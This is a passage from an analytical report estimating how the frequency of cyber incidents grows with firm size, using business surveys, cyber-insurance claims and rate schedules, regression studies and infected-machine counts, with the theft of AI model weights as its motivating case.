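| Malware other than ransomware | 7% | 12% | 23% | 3.6 times |
| Ransomware | 1% | 3% | 7% | about 7 times |
| Unauthorized access by staff | 1% | 3% | 6% | about 6 times |
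| Unauthorized access by outsiders | 1% | not given | 3% | about 3 times |
| Cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 4% | 6% | 2.0 times |

If a typical business has 5 staff and a typical large one has 600 (both guesses), a ratio of 2 corresponds to an exponent of 0.14 and a ratio of 7 to 0.41.

The gradient steepens from any attack to cyber crime, and it looks steeper still for ransomware. Beyond that, the evidence is too limited to show a trend. DSIT does give a ransomware figure for micro businesses, 1%, which puts the exponent from micro to medium businesses at 0.31, but rounding to whole percentages allows anything from 0.14 to 0.54. The last row is the strictest general category in the table, and its ratio is no higher than the one for phishing attempts. A year earlier, its ratio was about 4, because 15% of large businesses reported such a crime instead of 6%. The 6% represents about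 nine respondents.

The exponent is different when it is estimated from harmful incidents instead of crimes. In the latest survey, DSIT found no difference by size in the share of affected businesses that had a negative outcome. If the overall share of 19% applies to every size band, about 8% of micro and 12% of medium businesses had a harmful incident, which gives an exponent of only 0.13. But in the previous survey, medium and large businesses were more likely than average to have a negative outcome.

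The category closest to the theft of model weights is the loss or theft of assets, trade secrets or intellectual property. Among businesses that had a breach or attack, it affected 3% of large businesses and less than 0.5% of businesses overall. The 3% is roughly three firms, so this is only weak evidence that valuable information attracts thieves to large organizations.

### Canada and the European Union

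Statistics Canada asks only about incidents that had an impact on the business, which excludes most blocked phishing. Its sample for 2023 contained 12,462 enterprises with at least 10 staff, and 71% responded. That year, incidents affected 16% of all businesses and 30% of large ones.

Earlier years have a full breakdown, in the same size bands as the UK survey but without micro businesses. Global News reported Statistics Canada's 2021 figures as 16% of small, 25% of medium and 37% of large businesses. Statistics Canada's *About one-fifth of Canadian businesses were impacted by cyber security incidents* gave 18%, 29% and 43% for 2019. The exponent from small to medium businesses is 0.31 in 2021 and 0.34 in 2019.

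From small to medium businesses, the UK exponent is 0.33, which agrees with the Canadian survey over the same size range even though the Canadian definition is much narrower. The agreement is partly luck, because the UK figure alone is uncertain by about 0.13 over such a short range. The UK's lower figure of 0.18 includes micro businesses, so comparing it with the Canadian figures would make the stricter definition appear to nearly double the exponent.

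The definition of a breach has a much clearer effect on the share of businesses reporting one than on the exponent. Statistics Canada recalculated the UK results to include only incidents with an impact, and found that such incidents affected 12% of UK businesses in 2022. The UK survey's own headline figures since then, after a change in the wording, have been between 43% and 50%.

The EU's Eurostat uses the same three size classes as Canada, but its headline figure covers much more than attacks. EU Reporter gives the 2023 figure as 21.5% of enterprises having a security-related incident with consequences. Hardware or software failures made services unavailable at 18.0% of enterprises, so they were involved in most of these cases. An exponent calculated from the headline figure would mainly describe how the frequency of such failures varies with firm size, so estimating one for attacks requires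 the separate figures by cause.

Differences between countries are also large. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU countries least affected by ICT security incidents* (2025) lists 11.5% for Austria and 15.7% for Italy in the same data. Austria's figure is about half the EU average, a gap as wide as the one between all businesses and large businesses in Canada in 2023. Combining small firms from one country's survey with large firms from another's could therefore produce almost any exponent.

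### Correcting for silence and missed attacks in Italy

*Cyber attacks* (Biancotti, 2017) is an early attempt to correct a survey for attacks that firms had missed or would not admit. The Bank of Italy had asked 4,271 firms with at least 20 employees how many attacks had affected their systems or data, even slightly, in the past year. The share that gave no answer rose with firm size, from 7.6% of the smallest firms to 25.9% of the largest.

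Biancotti treated a refusal to answer the question about attacks as a sign of an attack, since a firm that had not been attacked could simply say so. On average, 3.6 times as many firms also declined this question as declined the survey's other security question, which asked who handled their security. Among the largest firms, the ratio was more than 5.

To correct for attacks that respondents had missed, Biancotti discarded the "no attacks" answers of those who had never heard of TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States that was often in the news. Biancotti reasoned that people this uninformed were also less likely to recognize a cyber attack, and they did report fewer attacks. Biancotti then used the remaining answers to estimate each of these firms' probability of an attack, with a regression on size, region, industry, exports and similar characteristics, and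 replaced each discarded answer with a random draw using that probability.

The first and last percentage columns below are Biancotti's. The middle one adds the silent firms to those that reported an attack.

| Staff | Reported an attack | Silent firms added | Missed attacks added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 49 | 29.2% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| 50 to 199 | 31.3% | 42.4% | 48.4% |
| 200 to 499 | 36.7% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
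| 500 or more | 34.8% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| β, from 20–49 to 200–499 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The two corrections move the exponent in opposite directions. Counting silence as an attack raises it, because large firms are more often silent, while adding missed attacks lowers it, because small firms miss attacks more often. Together, the corrections raise overall prevalence from 30% to 45%, but the exponent only from 0.12 to 0.17.

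Both corrections are rough. Some silent firms surely had no attack to report, and in a large company the respondent may not have known about one. Knowledge of a trade agreement is also a weak guide to whether a firm can detect an intruder, and the regression is fitted to data from firms that may have missed attacks. The true exponent could easily lie outside the range from 0.12 to 0.23.

The survey exponents are mostly well below the 0.5 to 0.85 found in public breach records, probably because surveys count many minor incidents that affect small and large firms alike. Yes-or-no questions also miss repeat incidents, which are more common at large firms. The gap is not explained by the breach records measuring size by revenue and the surveys by staff. Revenue tends to grow faster than staff, so restating the breach-record exponents in terms of staff would make them larger.

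### Checks before using a survey figure

Estimating the exponent starts with checking which businesses each percentage describes. DSIT gives phishing as 38% in one chart and 88% in the next, because the second covers only businesses that had a breach or attack. To show how frequency grows with size, percentages of victims have to be multiplied by the share of businesses in each size band that had a breach or attack.

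Some figures are shares of employees instead of firms. In the uncorrected Italian data, 30.2% of firms reported an attack, and those firms employed 35.6% of the workers. The second figure gives large firms more weight, so it already includes part of the size effect.

The number of respondents in each band, especially the top one, affects how precise the estimate is. The UK figure of 69% comes from 155 large businesses, so it has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the converted rate could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.46. DSIT advises against extrapolating from subgroups of its sample to the wider population.

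How a survey recruits firms also affects its results. The UK government's surveys from 2012 to 2015 used a self-selected online sample weighted towards large businesses, and DSIT considers them not comparable with the current series. Even within that series, the question about breaches and attacks changed in 2023/2024. Average counts need particular care because a few heavily attacked firms dominate them. Until 2024/2025, the questionnaire did not accept counts above 999, and in 12 cases respondents tried to give a higher number.

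Finally, a survey of a few thousand firms will contain almost no severe incidents. *The Price of Cyber (In)Security* (Biancotti, 2018) reports that in a later wave of the Italian survey, more than 90% of firms put the damage from attacks below €10,000, and only 0.1% put it above €200,000. Biancotti warns that the survey probably underestimates large incidents. An exponent estimated from such data describes common, mostly cheap incidents and may not hold for rare, costly ones such as the theft of model weights.

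## Estimating the exponent from insurance claims and prices

An insurer can divide its claims by a complete count of its policyholders, including those that had no incident. Policyholders also have a reason to report incidents, because they want the insurer to pay. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body of the insurance industry, puts the average payout at close to 70% of the cost of an incident for small and medium-sized firms in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. It also cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses that policyholders reported fell within their coverage.

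Claims frequency is the number of claims in a year divided by the number of policies, so it is already a rate and needs no conversion from prevalence. But a breach leads to a claim only if the firm has bought a policy, the policy covers the event, and the firm asks for payment. Any of these conditions can depend on the firm's size, in which case claims grow with size at a different pace from breaches.

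### Coalition's revenue bands

Coalition (2026), a US cyber insurer, bases its yearly figures on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. For 2025, Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports a claims frequency of 1.21% for firms with less than $25 million in revenue, 5.72% for firms above $100 million, and 1.54% overall. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) covers 2024 and includes the frequency for firms with $25 million to $100 million in revenue.

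| Annual revenue | Frequency, 2024 | Frequency, 2025 | Share of claims, 2024 | Implied share of policies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $25M | 1.07% | 1.21% | 64% | 89% |
| $25M to $100M | 3.99% | about 3.3% (inferred) | 20% | 7% |
| More than $100M | 5.97% | 5.72% | 16% | 4% |
| All | 1.48% | 1.54% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the others. A band's share of policies is its share of claims multiplied by the overall frequency and divided by the band's own frequency. The three shares add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that the published figures are consistent. If the mix of policies stayed the same in 2025, the middle band's frequency must have been about 3.3% to produce the overall 1.54%. Small changes in the mix could move this estimate to anywhere between 3% and 4%.

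In 2025, claims were 4.7 times as frequent in the top revenue band as in the bottom one. Calculating an exponent from this requires assuming a typical revenue for each band, because both are open-ended. If the typical revenues are $5 million and $150 million, they differ by a factor of 30 and β = ln 4.7 / ln 30 = 0.46. If they are $2 million and $200 million, they differ by a factor of 100 and β = 0.34. The same calculation for 2024 gives 0.37 to 0.51.

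Sampling error affects the exponent less than this choice does. With 100,000 policies and the 2024 mix, the top band would have about 4,000 policies and 230 claims. The margin of error would be about 13% in that band's claim frequency, or 0.04 in the exponent.

The middle band's data suggest that the relation flattens among larger firms. If typical revenues are $3 million, $50 million and $200 million, the 2024 exponent is 0.47 between the bottom and middle bands and 0.29 between the middle and top bands. But if the typical firm in the top band had revenue of only $130 million, the second exponent would be 0.42 and the flattening would almost disappear.

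These exponents are below most of the 0.5 to 0.85 range found in public breach records, and they describe a different mix of events. In 2025, 31% of Coalition's claims were for business email compromise, in which criminals get into a company's email account, and 27% were for funds transfer fraud, in which they trick a company or its bank into sending them money. Ransomware accounted for 21%. An exponent estimated from Coalition's data therefore mainly describes email fraud, which takes far less skill than stealing a closely guarded file.

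### Chubb's figures for three regions

Chubb, one of the largest commercial insurers, covers more large companies than Coalition does. Its *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives claims per 100 policies for small, middle-market and large firms from 2020 to 2025. The table shows the 2025 figures and the unweighted six-year averages. Chubb publishes no exponents, so those in the last column are estimates based on the assumption that typical large firms have between 100 and 1,000 times the revenue of typical small ones.

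| Region | Period | Small | Middle | Large | Large compared with small | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2025 | 1.39 | 5.22 | 9.95 | 7.2 times | 0.28 to 0.43 |
| United States | 2020–2025 | 1.58 | 7.88 | 15.31 | 9.7 times | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| Europe and UK | 2025 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.1 times | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Europe and UK | 2020–2025 | 1.31 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 2.5 times | 0.13 to 0.20 |
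| Australia and New Zealand | 2025 | 0.29 | 1.34 | 14.22 | 49 times | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 2020–2025 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 12.59 | 28 times | 0.48 to 0.73 |

The US range is close to Coalition's, even though Chubb's bands reach much larger firms. Chubb's 2025 figures show almost no effect of size in Europe, but a stronger effect in Australia and New Zealand than most breach records show. The figures for all three regions come from one insurer in one year, so differences in how insurers define an incident can't explain the contrast.

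Single years are unreliable, though, so the six-year averages are a better guide. In Europe, the frequency for small firms rose by 86% between 2024 and 2025, from 0.85 to 1.58, while the frequency for large firms fell from 2.31 to 1.75. This reduced the exponent from between 0.14 and 0.22 to nearly zero. In the United States, the frequency for large firms fell by a third over the same period, from 15.16 to 9.95. Chubb doesn't publish how many policies are in each band, so it's hard to tell how much of these changes is due to chance.

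Chubb's documents also give different size bands for European firms. The global report and its French edition, Chubb's *Rapport 2026 sur les sinistres cyber* (2026), use bands of up to $10 million, $11 million to $499 million, and $500 million or more. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives the same frequencies but attaches them to the US bands (up to $99 million, $100 million to $999 million, and $1 billion or more). Insurance Times (2026) also uses the US bands, converted to pounds.

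The discrepancy hardly affects the European exponent. Typical small and large firms might have $2 million and $1 billion under the first set of bands, a ratio of 500, and $10 million and $3 billion under the second, a ratio of 300. Both ratios are within the range that the table already allows. The discrepancy matters more for comparing Europe with the United States. Chubb concludes from the similar frequencies among small firms that attackers target them equally often in both places and that their security is similar. This conclusion doesn't follow if the European figure covers firms with up to $10 million and the American one covers firms with up to $99 million, because the two groups are not comparable.

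### Claims that need no intrusion

Chubb attributes the lower frequencies at Europe's middle-market and large firms mostly to an absence of third-party litigation. In the United States, customers often sue after a breach, and they also sue over how a company handles data when no breach has occurred. Cyber policies can cover both kinds of lawsuit.

An insurance claim can arise without anyone breaking into a system, as happened in one of Chubb's cases. A subscription website used a tracking pixel, a small piece of code that passed its users' identities to other companies. Several law firms sent thousands of demands alleging that this violated the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping. Chubb settled the claims for about $6.5 million. In 2025, 72% of the privacy allegations against Coalition's policyholders cited the same act.

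The difference in claims between the regions gives a rough upper estimate of how much litigation contributes. If European and American firms of the same size suffer intrusions equally often, and lawsuits explain the whole difference, then lawsuits would account for 17% of US claims over the six years at small firms, 67% at middle-market firms and 79% at large ones. The exponent for the remaining US claims would be the European one, 0.13 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for all US claims, so more than half of the American size effect would come from lawsuits.

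It's plausible that lawsuits grow with size in this way, since a large company has more customers who can sue and more money to pay them. But large firms in Australia and New Zealand have about as many claims on average as American ones, and four times as many as European ones, even though Chubb describes the legal environment there as relatively benign too. Chubb even uses that environment to explain why middle-market frequency there is close to Europe's. Something other than litigation must raise the frequency for large firms. It could be a few policies with unusual risks, but it isn't a single bad year, because the figure has stayed between 7 and 17 for six years. Litigation probably explains part of the US gradient, but Chubb's figures are too coarse to show how much.

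Attacks on suppliers also produce claims at firms that were not themselves attacked. Chubb describes a small retailer that lost $1.2 million when ransomware shut down the company that supplied its sales software. Large firms may be more exposed to supplier attacks. In 2024, hackers attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of US healthcare. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the attack affected nearly 23% of healthcare businesses with more than $100 million in revenue and 11% of those with $25 million to $100 million. A ransomware attack on CDK Global, a software supplier, affected nearly 75% of car dealers with more than $100 million in revenue. Each attack was a single intrusion but could generate hundreds of claims, with more claims per policy at the larger firms.

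Both effects push the claims exponent above the exponent for intrusions into the insured firm itself.

### Deductibles, underwriting and limits

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A firm with a $100,000 deductible has little reason to claim for an incident that cost $60,000, so small incidents can be missing from claims data. Large firms can absorb bigger losses and tend to choose larger deductibles, but incidents also cost them more. Deductibles therefore make the estimated exponent too low only if they grow faster with firm size than incident costs do.

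Suppose that the chance of an incident costing more than x is (x/m)^(−α), where m sets the general level of costs. If m grows with firm size as s^γ and the deductible grows as s^δ, the share of incidents above the deductible changes as s^(−α(δ−γ)), and the exponent that appears in the claims is

β(claims) = β − α(δ − γ)

Coalition's average loss in 2025 was $77,000 in its lowest revenue band and $268,000 in its highest, or 3.5 times as much. If, for illustration, deductibles were 10 times larger in the highest band and α were 0.4, deductibles there would be 2.9 times larger relative to the average loss, and the claims data would miss an extra third of that band's incidents. Adding those incidents back would raise the frequency ratio between the bands from 4.7 to 7.2. For firms 30 times apart in revenue, the exponent would rise from 0.46 to 0.58.

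The true correction for Coalition is probably smaller. In 2025, 64% of its closed claims cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket, so its policyholders evidently report many incidents that a deductible would normally discourage them from reporting.

Underwriting, in which an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price, also changes who is in the data. Insurers can reject applicants with weak security or require them to improve it. Many continue to intervene after selling the policy, and Coalition reports that its policyholders fixed more than 32,000 security problems in 2024. If an insurer examines large applicants more closely than small ones, the large firms it covers are safer than large firms in general, and the estimated exponent is too low. The estimate is also too low if small firms mostly buy insurance when they have a particular reason to worry. Strict screening of small applicants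 would have the opposite effect.

The exponent can change within a few years. In Chubb's US data, it fell from between 0.34 and 0.51 in 2020 to between 0.29 and 0.44 in 2022, as claims frequency fell by 53% at small firms and by 66% at large ones. Chubb attributes the drop in claims to improvements in its clients' security, but dropping risky clients would also lower the frequency, and Chubb doesn't separate the two effects.

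Coalition says its policyholders have 73% fewer claims than the industry average, but this comparison divides total claims by total policies without adjusting for firm size. Almost all of Coalition's policyholders are small firms, so its average would be low even if its underwriting had no effect.

A policy limit is the most that an insurer will pay. It lowers the average payout, especially at large firms, but doesn't affect whether a claim occurs, so it has no direct effect on the frequency exponent. Limits can affect the estimate indirectly when a large company needs more cover than one insurer will sell and buys several policies in layers. The upper layers pay only when a loss has used up the ones below, so they rarely have claims. If an insurer counts them along with its other policies, the claims frequency for large firms looks lower than it is, and so does the exponent.

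### Claims without a count of policies

The largest public summary of claims comes from NetDiligence, a US cyber risk company, but it can't be used to calculate claim frequency. Its *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024 that various insurers contributed. Firms with less than $2 billion in revenue made 98% of these claims, which could mean that large firms rarely have incidents or that few policyholders are large.

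Without the number of policies, we can't tell whether large firms file claims more or less often than smaller ones. If large firms held 0.2% of the policies, their 2% of the claims would mean about 10 times the frequency of smaller firms. The frequencies would be equal if they held 2% of the policies, and large firms would have about half the frequency if they held 4%. The number of large-company claims also depends on which claims insurers choose to send. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the study's organizers asked insurers to share a larger percentage of their claims, especially those of companies with more than $2 billion in revenue.

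The same data are more useful for estimating severity, which needs no denominator. According to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*, large companies account for 51% of the insured losses in the study, so their average insured loss is about 50 times that of smaller firms. The two groups' average revenues are $12.5 billion and $108 million, a ratio of 116, which gives a severity exponent of roughly 0.8.

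That exponent is only approximate because average revenue is a poor guide to the typical firm's revenue. NetDiligence's smaller firms average $108 million in revenue, but about 60% of all claims with a known revenue come from firms below $50 million. A few firms close to the $2 billion boundary pull the average up. The same problem affects frequency exponents calculated from the average revenue in insurers' size bands.

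### How a rate schedule sets a price

Insurers' prices also reflect how they think size affects risk. In the United States, many insurers must file their pricing formulas with state regulators, which makes the formulas public. Each insurer's filed rate schedule lists a base price for each revenue band and a set of factors to multiply it by.

For *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) searched California's filings for cyber insurance. They found 131 and kept the 26 that had usable schedules. They excluded filings that, for example, had flat prices (40 of them), priced additional layers of cover, or applied to a single industry. They then calculated the price of every combination of limit and deductible for an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue, which gave 6,828 prices.

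One schedule that they reproduce in part works like this:

| Annual revenue | Base price |
|---|---|
| Up to $10M | $1,914 |
| $10M to $20M | $2,603 |
| $20M to $50M | $3,502 |
| $50M to $100M | $5,225 |

The base price covers losses of up to $1 million with a deductible of $10,000. For the retailer, Woods and colleagues start from $5,225 and multiply by 0.95 for a $25,000 deductible, by 1 for a $1 million limit, and by 1 for its industry's risk class, which gives $4,964 a year. Underwriters can usually adjust such a price at their discretion, often by up to 25% in either direction.

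The geometric midpoints of the second and fourth bands are $14 million and $71 million, which are a factor of 5 apart. The price exponent between them is

ln(5,225/2,603) / ln 5 = 0.43

The exponent is 0.37 from the second revenue band to the third and 0.50 from the third to the fourth. The lowest band has no clear midpoint, but a typical revenue of $2 million to $5 million would give an exponent of only 0.16 to 0.30 between the first band and the second. Some insurers charge their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, which implies an exponent of 0.67 if the customers' revenues differ by a factor of 1,000, and 0.5 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

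Rate schedules list prices for firms of different sizes at the same deductible and limit, so customers' choices of cover don't distort the comparison as they can in claims data.

### What a price exponent measures

A price is not a frequency, though. Leaving out taxes and competition, an insurer that wants to cover its costs charges about

price = fixed costs + loading × claims frequency × average payout

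where fixed costs include selling and administering the policy, and the loading is a multiplier for profit and other expenses. The exponents of frequency and average payout add up, as they do for lost records, so growing payouts push the price exponent above the frequency exponent. Fixed costs push it down because they are the same for every customer. The two effects can cancel, but there's no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

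Even modest fixed costs can noticeably lower the exponent estimated from the prices of small policies. If $1,000 of each price in the example were fixed, the remainder would grow from $1,603 to $4,225, and its exponent would be 0.60 instead of 0.43. With $1,500 fixed, the exponent would be 0.76. Fixed costs would also explain why the price rises so slowly with size among the smallest firms.

As a rough comparison, multiplying frequency by average loss in Coalition's 2025 claims gives an expected loss of about $930 per policy in the lowest revenue band and $15,300 in the highest, or 16 times as much. If firms in the two bands differ in revenue by a factor of 30 to 100, the exponent for expected loss is between 0.61 and 0.82. The price schedule would match this if it included fixed costs of about $1,000 to $1,700 per policy, which is plausible, although the schedule comes from a different insurer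 and is years older than the claims. A price exponent of 0.43 is therefore compatible with a frequency exponent of 0.34 to 0.46 but doesn't independently confirm that range.

In principle, the factors for deductibles and limits can separate frequency from severity. If prices equal expected payouts, the price of a policy with deductible D and limit L is

price = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from x = D to x = D + L

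where X is the firm's loss in a year. When the deductible rises from D₁ to D₂, the insurer stops paying for the part of each loss that lies between them. The fall in price, divided by D₂ − D₁, is then roughly the yearly chance of a loss larger than an amount in that range. (The top of the covered range also moves up slightly, but this changes little.)

For the $50 million retailer, raising the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000 saves 5% of $5,225, or $261. Dividing by the $15,000 difference gives a yearly chance of about 1.7% for a loss above roughly $10,000 to $25,000. Raising the deductible from $50,000 to $100,000 saves $366, and the same calculation gives 0.7%. Raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million costs $690 more, which implies a chance of about 0.07% for a loss above roughly $1 million to $2 million. These percentages are too high if part of the price pays for expenses and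 profit.

The schedule uses the same factors in every revenue band, so for smaller firms each of these chances falls in proportion to the base price. For a firm with $10 million to $20 million in revenue, they are half as large at every level of loss. Taken literally, the schedule implies that size affects how often losses happen but not how large they are, which would make 0.43 a pure frequency exponent.

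Insurers probably don't believe that losses are the same size at small and large firms, since Coalition's and NetDiligence's data both show much larger losses at larger firms. Using the same factors for every firm makes the table easier to fill in. Woods and colleagues note that most of the schedules do this, though some insurers vary the deductible factor with revenue.

Woods and colleagues extended the idea to all 6,828 prices. For each schedule, they used a computer search to look for the loss distribution whose expected payouts came closest to the listed prices. Combining the results from all 26 schedules, they estimated that the retailer had a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. They did this for only one revenue, so the study gives no exponent. Applying the method to several revenues could produce one, but it would still require assuming that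 the factors don't depend on size.

Insurers may also set prices without knowing much about losses. Across the 26 schedules, the base premium for cyber liability cover ranged from $1,196 to $21,084. One insurer cut its price by more than 40% after nine years. Woods and colleagues point out that insurers may deliberately charge too little to gather data on a new risk or to balance their exposure to natural disasters. Peters, Malavasi and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber loss model risk translates to premium mispricing and risk sensitivity*, found that even a careful actuary has little to rely on, because a few enormous losses dominate the data. Depending on how the actuary estimates the chance of such losses, the same records can produce an affordable premium or one so high that the risk is uninsurable.

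An exponent from a rate schedule is therefore best read as insurers' opinion about how expected losses grow with size.

### Regressions on firm size

A regression could in principle improve on size bands by using each firm's actual revenue and adjusting for industry and country. But several well-known actuarial studies model the cost of an incident, not the number of incidents. As Woods and colleagues describe it, Romanosky's 2016 study used 265 incidents to relate total cost to revenue, industry, records lost and earlier incidents. It also estimated frequencies by industry, but grouped firms of all sizes together. A 2019 study by Eling and a co-author related the size of individual losses to revenue and industry.

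Simulation results depend on their assumptions. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adapts an epidemic model to firms made up of several subunits. In its simulations, larger firms are less likely to become infected but lose more when they do. The lower chance of infection would mean a negative exponent, which no claims or breach data support. This result comes from how the model represents firms and the spread of an attack, not from observations of real firms.

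In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), Malavasi, Peters and colleagues modeled the number of incidents per company per year. They started with 132,126 events from Advisen, a commercial database of publicly known incidents, and kept the 3,792 that had a known financial loss and full information about the company. They fitted a separate Poisson regression to each type of incident, with the logarithm of the expected count as a sum of the effects of revenue, number of employees, sector, country, year and whether an event had spread within or between companies.

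They divided companies into thirds by revenue and separately by number of employees, using the lowest third as the baseline each time. The table gives their score ratios for the other two thirds. A positive value means more incidents than in the lowest third, and a value further from zero means stronger evidence of a difference, but not necessarily a larger effect.

| Type of incident | Middle third, revenue | Top third, revenue | Middle third, staff | Top third, staff |
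|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious data breach | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Phishing and social engineering | −3.9 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Cyber extortion | −4.0 | −3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Fraudulent use of identities or accounts | −8.5 | −6.4 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Unauthorized contact or disclosure | 6.6 | 4.8 | −4.2 | −6.8 |

Phishing, extortion and identity fraud increase with staff but decrease with revenue. Malavasi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companies with low revenue per employee lack technical know-how or economies of scale. Privacy violations, such as contacting people without permission, decrease with staff but increase with revenue. Malicious data breaches, the category closest to the theft of valuable files, are more frequent among companies in the top third by either staff or revenue.

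Large companies can still have more phishing incidents despite the negative values, because the regression includes revenue and staff together, so each value compares companies that are similar on the other measure. Suppose a similar regression used continuous sizes and found that incidents grow as staff^0.6 × revenue^(−0.2). If revenue grows as staff^1.3, as it does among Japanese firms, then incidents grow as staff to the power 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.34, so a larger company would still have more incidents.

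The score ratios can't be converted into exponents, because they don't include the size of each effect. Even the underlying coefficients would be hard to use, because every company in the sample had at least one recorded loss. The regression would therefore understate the effect of size, as Cyentia's victims-only denominator does.

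## Counting machines and sites instead of revenue and staff

Attackers break into computers, and revenue and staff are only proxies for how many an organization has. Some researchers have counted computers, internet addresses or websites directly. When the count is good, their exponents are mostly between 0.8 and 0.95, higher than most exponents based on revenue or staff. But these studies mainly track infected machines and misused websites, whose numbers can grow much faster with size than the number of breaches does.

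### How loosely staff and addresses track machines

Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues (2019), in *Mind Your Own Business*, analyzed records from 82 million Windows computers at 28,000 organizations, all customers of the security company Symantec, between April 2015 and December 2017. For the 20 industries with the most computers, they also list the number of employees and of public internet (IP) addresses. Dividing one total by another shows how badly these measures substitute for each other:

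| Industry | Computers per employee | Public IP addresses per computer |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.0 | 400 |
| Banks | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Healthcare providers | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Machinery | 0.9 | 9 |
| Hotels, restaurants and leisure | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The computer counts probably include machines that organizations replaced during those three years, so the true ratios are somewhat lower. Even so, a software company has about 15 times as many computers per employee as a hotel chain, and a study that measures size by staff treats the two as equally exposed if they have the same number of employees. Counting addresses is no better, because many office computers can share one public address and some companies hold hundreds of addresses per computer.

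### Infected machines and breached organizations

Suppose an organization has n machines, each with the same chance h of becoming infected in a year. The expected number of infected machines is n·h, which grows linearly with n. This is true however strongly the infections cluster, because expected values add even when events depend on one another.

The number of separate incidents is smaller, because one intrusion can infect many machines. If an average incident infects c machines, then

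incidents = infected machines / c

If the number of infected machines grows as n^β and the number infected per incident, c, grows as n^γ, the number of incidents grows as n^(β−γ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of machines become infected each year at a company with 1,000 machines and at one with 100,000. The smaller company then has 10 infected machines a year and the larger one has 1,000, so β = 1. If an average incident infects 10 machines at the smaller company and 200 at the larger one, the smaller has 1 incident a year and the larger has 5, and the exponent for incidents is ln 5 / ln 100 ≈ 0.35.

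Most infections also never turn into a serious breach. Kotzias and colleagues cite an earlier study of a multinational company with 85,000 computers, 15% of which encountered malware within four months. That is more than 100 computers a day, but it would be wrong to count each one as a breach. For the theft of model weights, it is more useful to count incidents than infected machines, because a thief gains nothing by stealing the same file from a second machine.

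The Symantec records show how much the two outcomes can differ. In the next table, the broad estimate counts every file with a poor reputation that Kotzias and colleagues could not identify as harmless, and the conservative estimate counts only programs that at least four antivirus products flagged. Both include unwanted software such as adware. The ransomware percentages are calculated from the study's counts of computers and organizations.

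| Encountered during the study | Share of computers | Share of organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or unwanted software, broad estimate | 41% | 97% |
| Malicious or unwanted software, conservative estimate | 13% | 91% |
| Any ransomware | 0.13% | 31% |
| WannaCry ransomware | 0.04% | 3% |
| Locky ransomware | 0.02% | 19% |

(The study itself puts ransomware at 0.02% of computers, but it counts 103,000 affected computers out of 82 million, which is 0.13%.)

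The ransomware WannaCry could copy itself from one computer to another. It reached 30,100 computers at only 872 organizations, an average of about 35 each. Petya, another ransomware family, averaged 72 computers per affected organization. Locky reached 20,300 computers at 5,200 organizations, an average of about 4 each. WannaCry was therefore about 1.5 times as common as Locky by number of computers, but only a sixth as common by number of organizations. If every computer had faced the same independent risk, the ransomware on more computers would also have appeared at more organizations.

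Security weaknesses show the same pattern as infections. Kotzias and colleagues found 1.5 million internet-facing servers that nobody had updated in two and a half years. These made up 2% of the servers in the study, but about 43% of the organizations had at least one.

### Do encounters keep pace with the number of computers?

Kotzias and colleagues don't break their results down by number of computers, so the study gives no exponent. But they report that every organization that stayed clean had fewer than 100 computers, and most had only one. This is enough for a rough lower limit.

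On the conservative estimate, 13% of computers had an encounter, which converts to −ln(1 − 0.13) = 0.14 encounters per computer over the whole period. If encounters grew only as the square root of the number of computers, organizations with 100 computers would average 1.4 encounters, and about a quarter of them (e^(−1.4)) would have had none. But all of them had at least one, so encounters seem to grow with an exponent above 0.5 among small organizations. This argument fails if computers in single-computer organizations had a much higher encounter rate than average, which is possible because most computers in the study belonged to large organizations.

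Larger organizations differ in other ways too. At banks, which average about 15,000 computers each, 16% of computers had an encounter on the broad estimate, compared with 76% at makers of electrical equipment. Banks own a fifth of the computers in the study, so an exponent estimated across all industries would partly reflect how well banks protect themselves. Among organizations with at least 1,000 computers, the ten fastest at installing updates covered 90% of their machines within 10 days, while the slowest took 500 days on average and encountered more malicious software.

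The number of machines can also create a misleading correlation. Half of the organizations with at least one computer running Windows XP, an outdated system, encountered ransomware, compared with 31% of all organizations. But an organization with thousands of computers is more likely to have at least one old machine and at least one infected machine, even if the two are unrelated. Nearly three quarters of the organizations still using Windows XP in 2017 had more than 100 computers. Old software may well have been a cause too, since WannaCry exploited a flaw that later Windows versions had fixed.

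### Infected customers of internet providers

Internet service providers vary much more in size. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) compared 200 providers in 40 countries, each with between 3,000 and 44 million subscribers. They estimated the number of infected machines from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. Networks of infected computers, known as botnets, sent 80% to 90% of all spam at the time, so an IP address that contacted the trap probably had at least one infected machine behind it. From 2005 to 2008, 138 million IP addresses contacted the trap.

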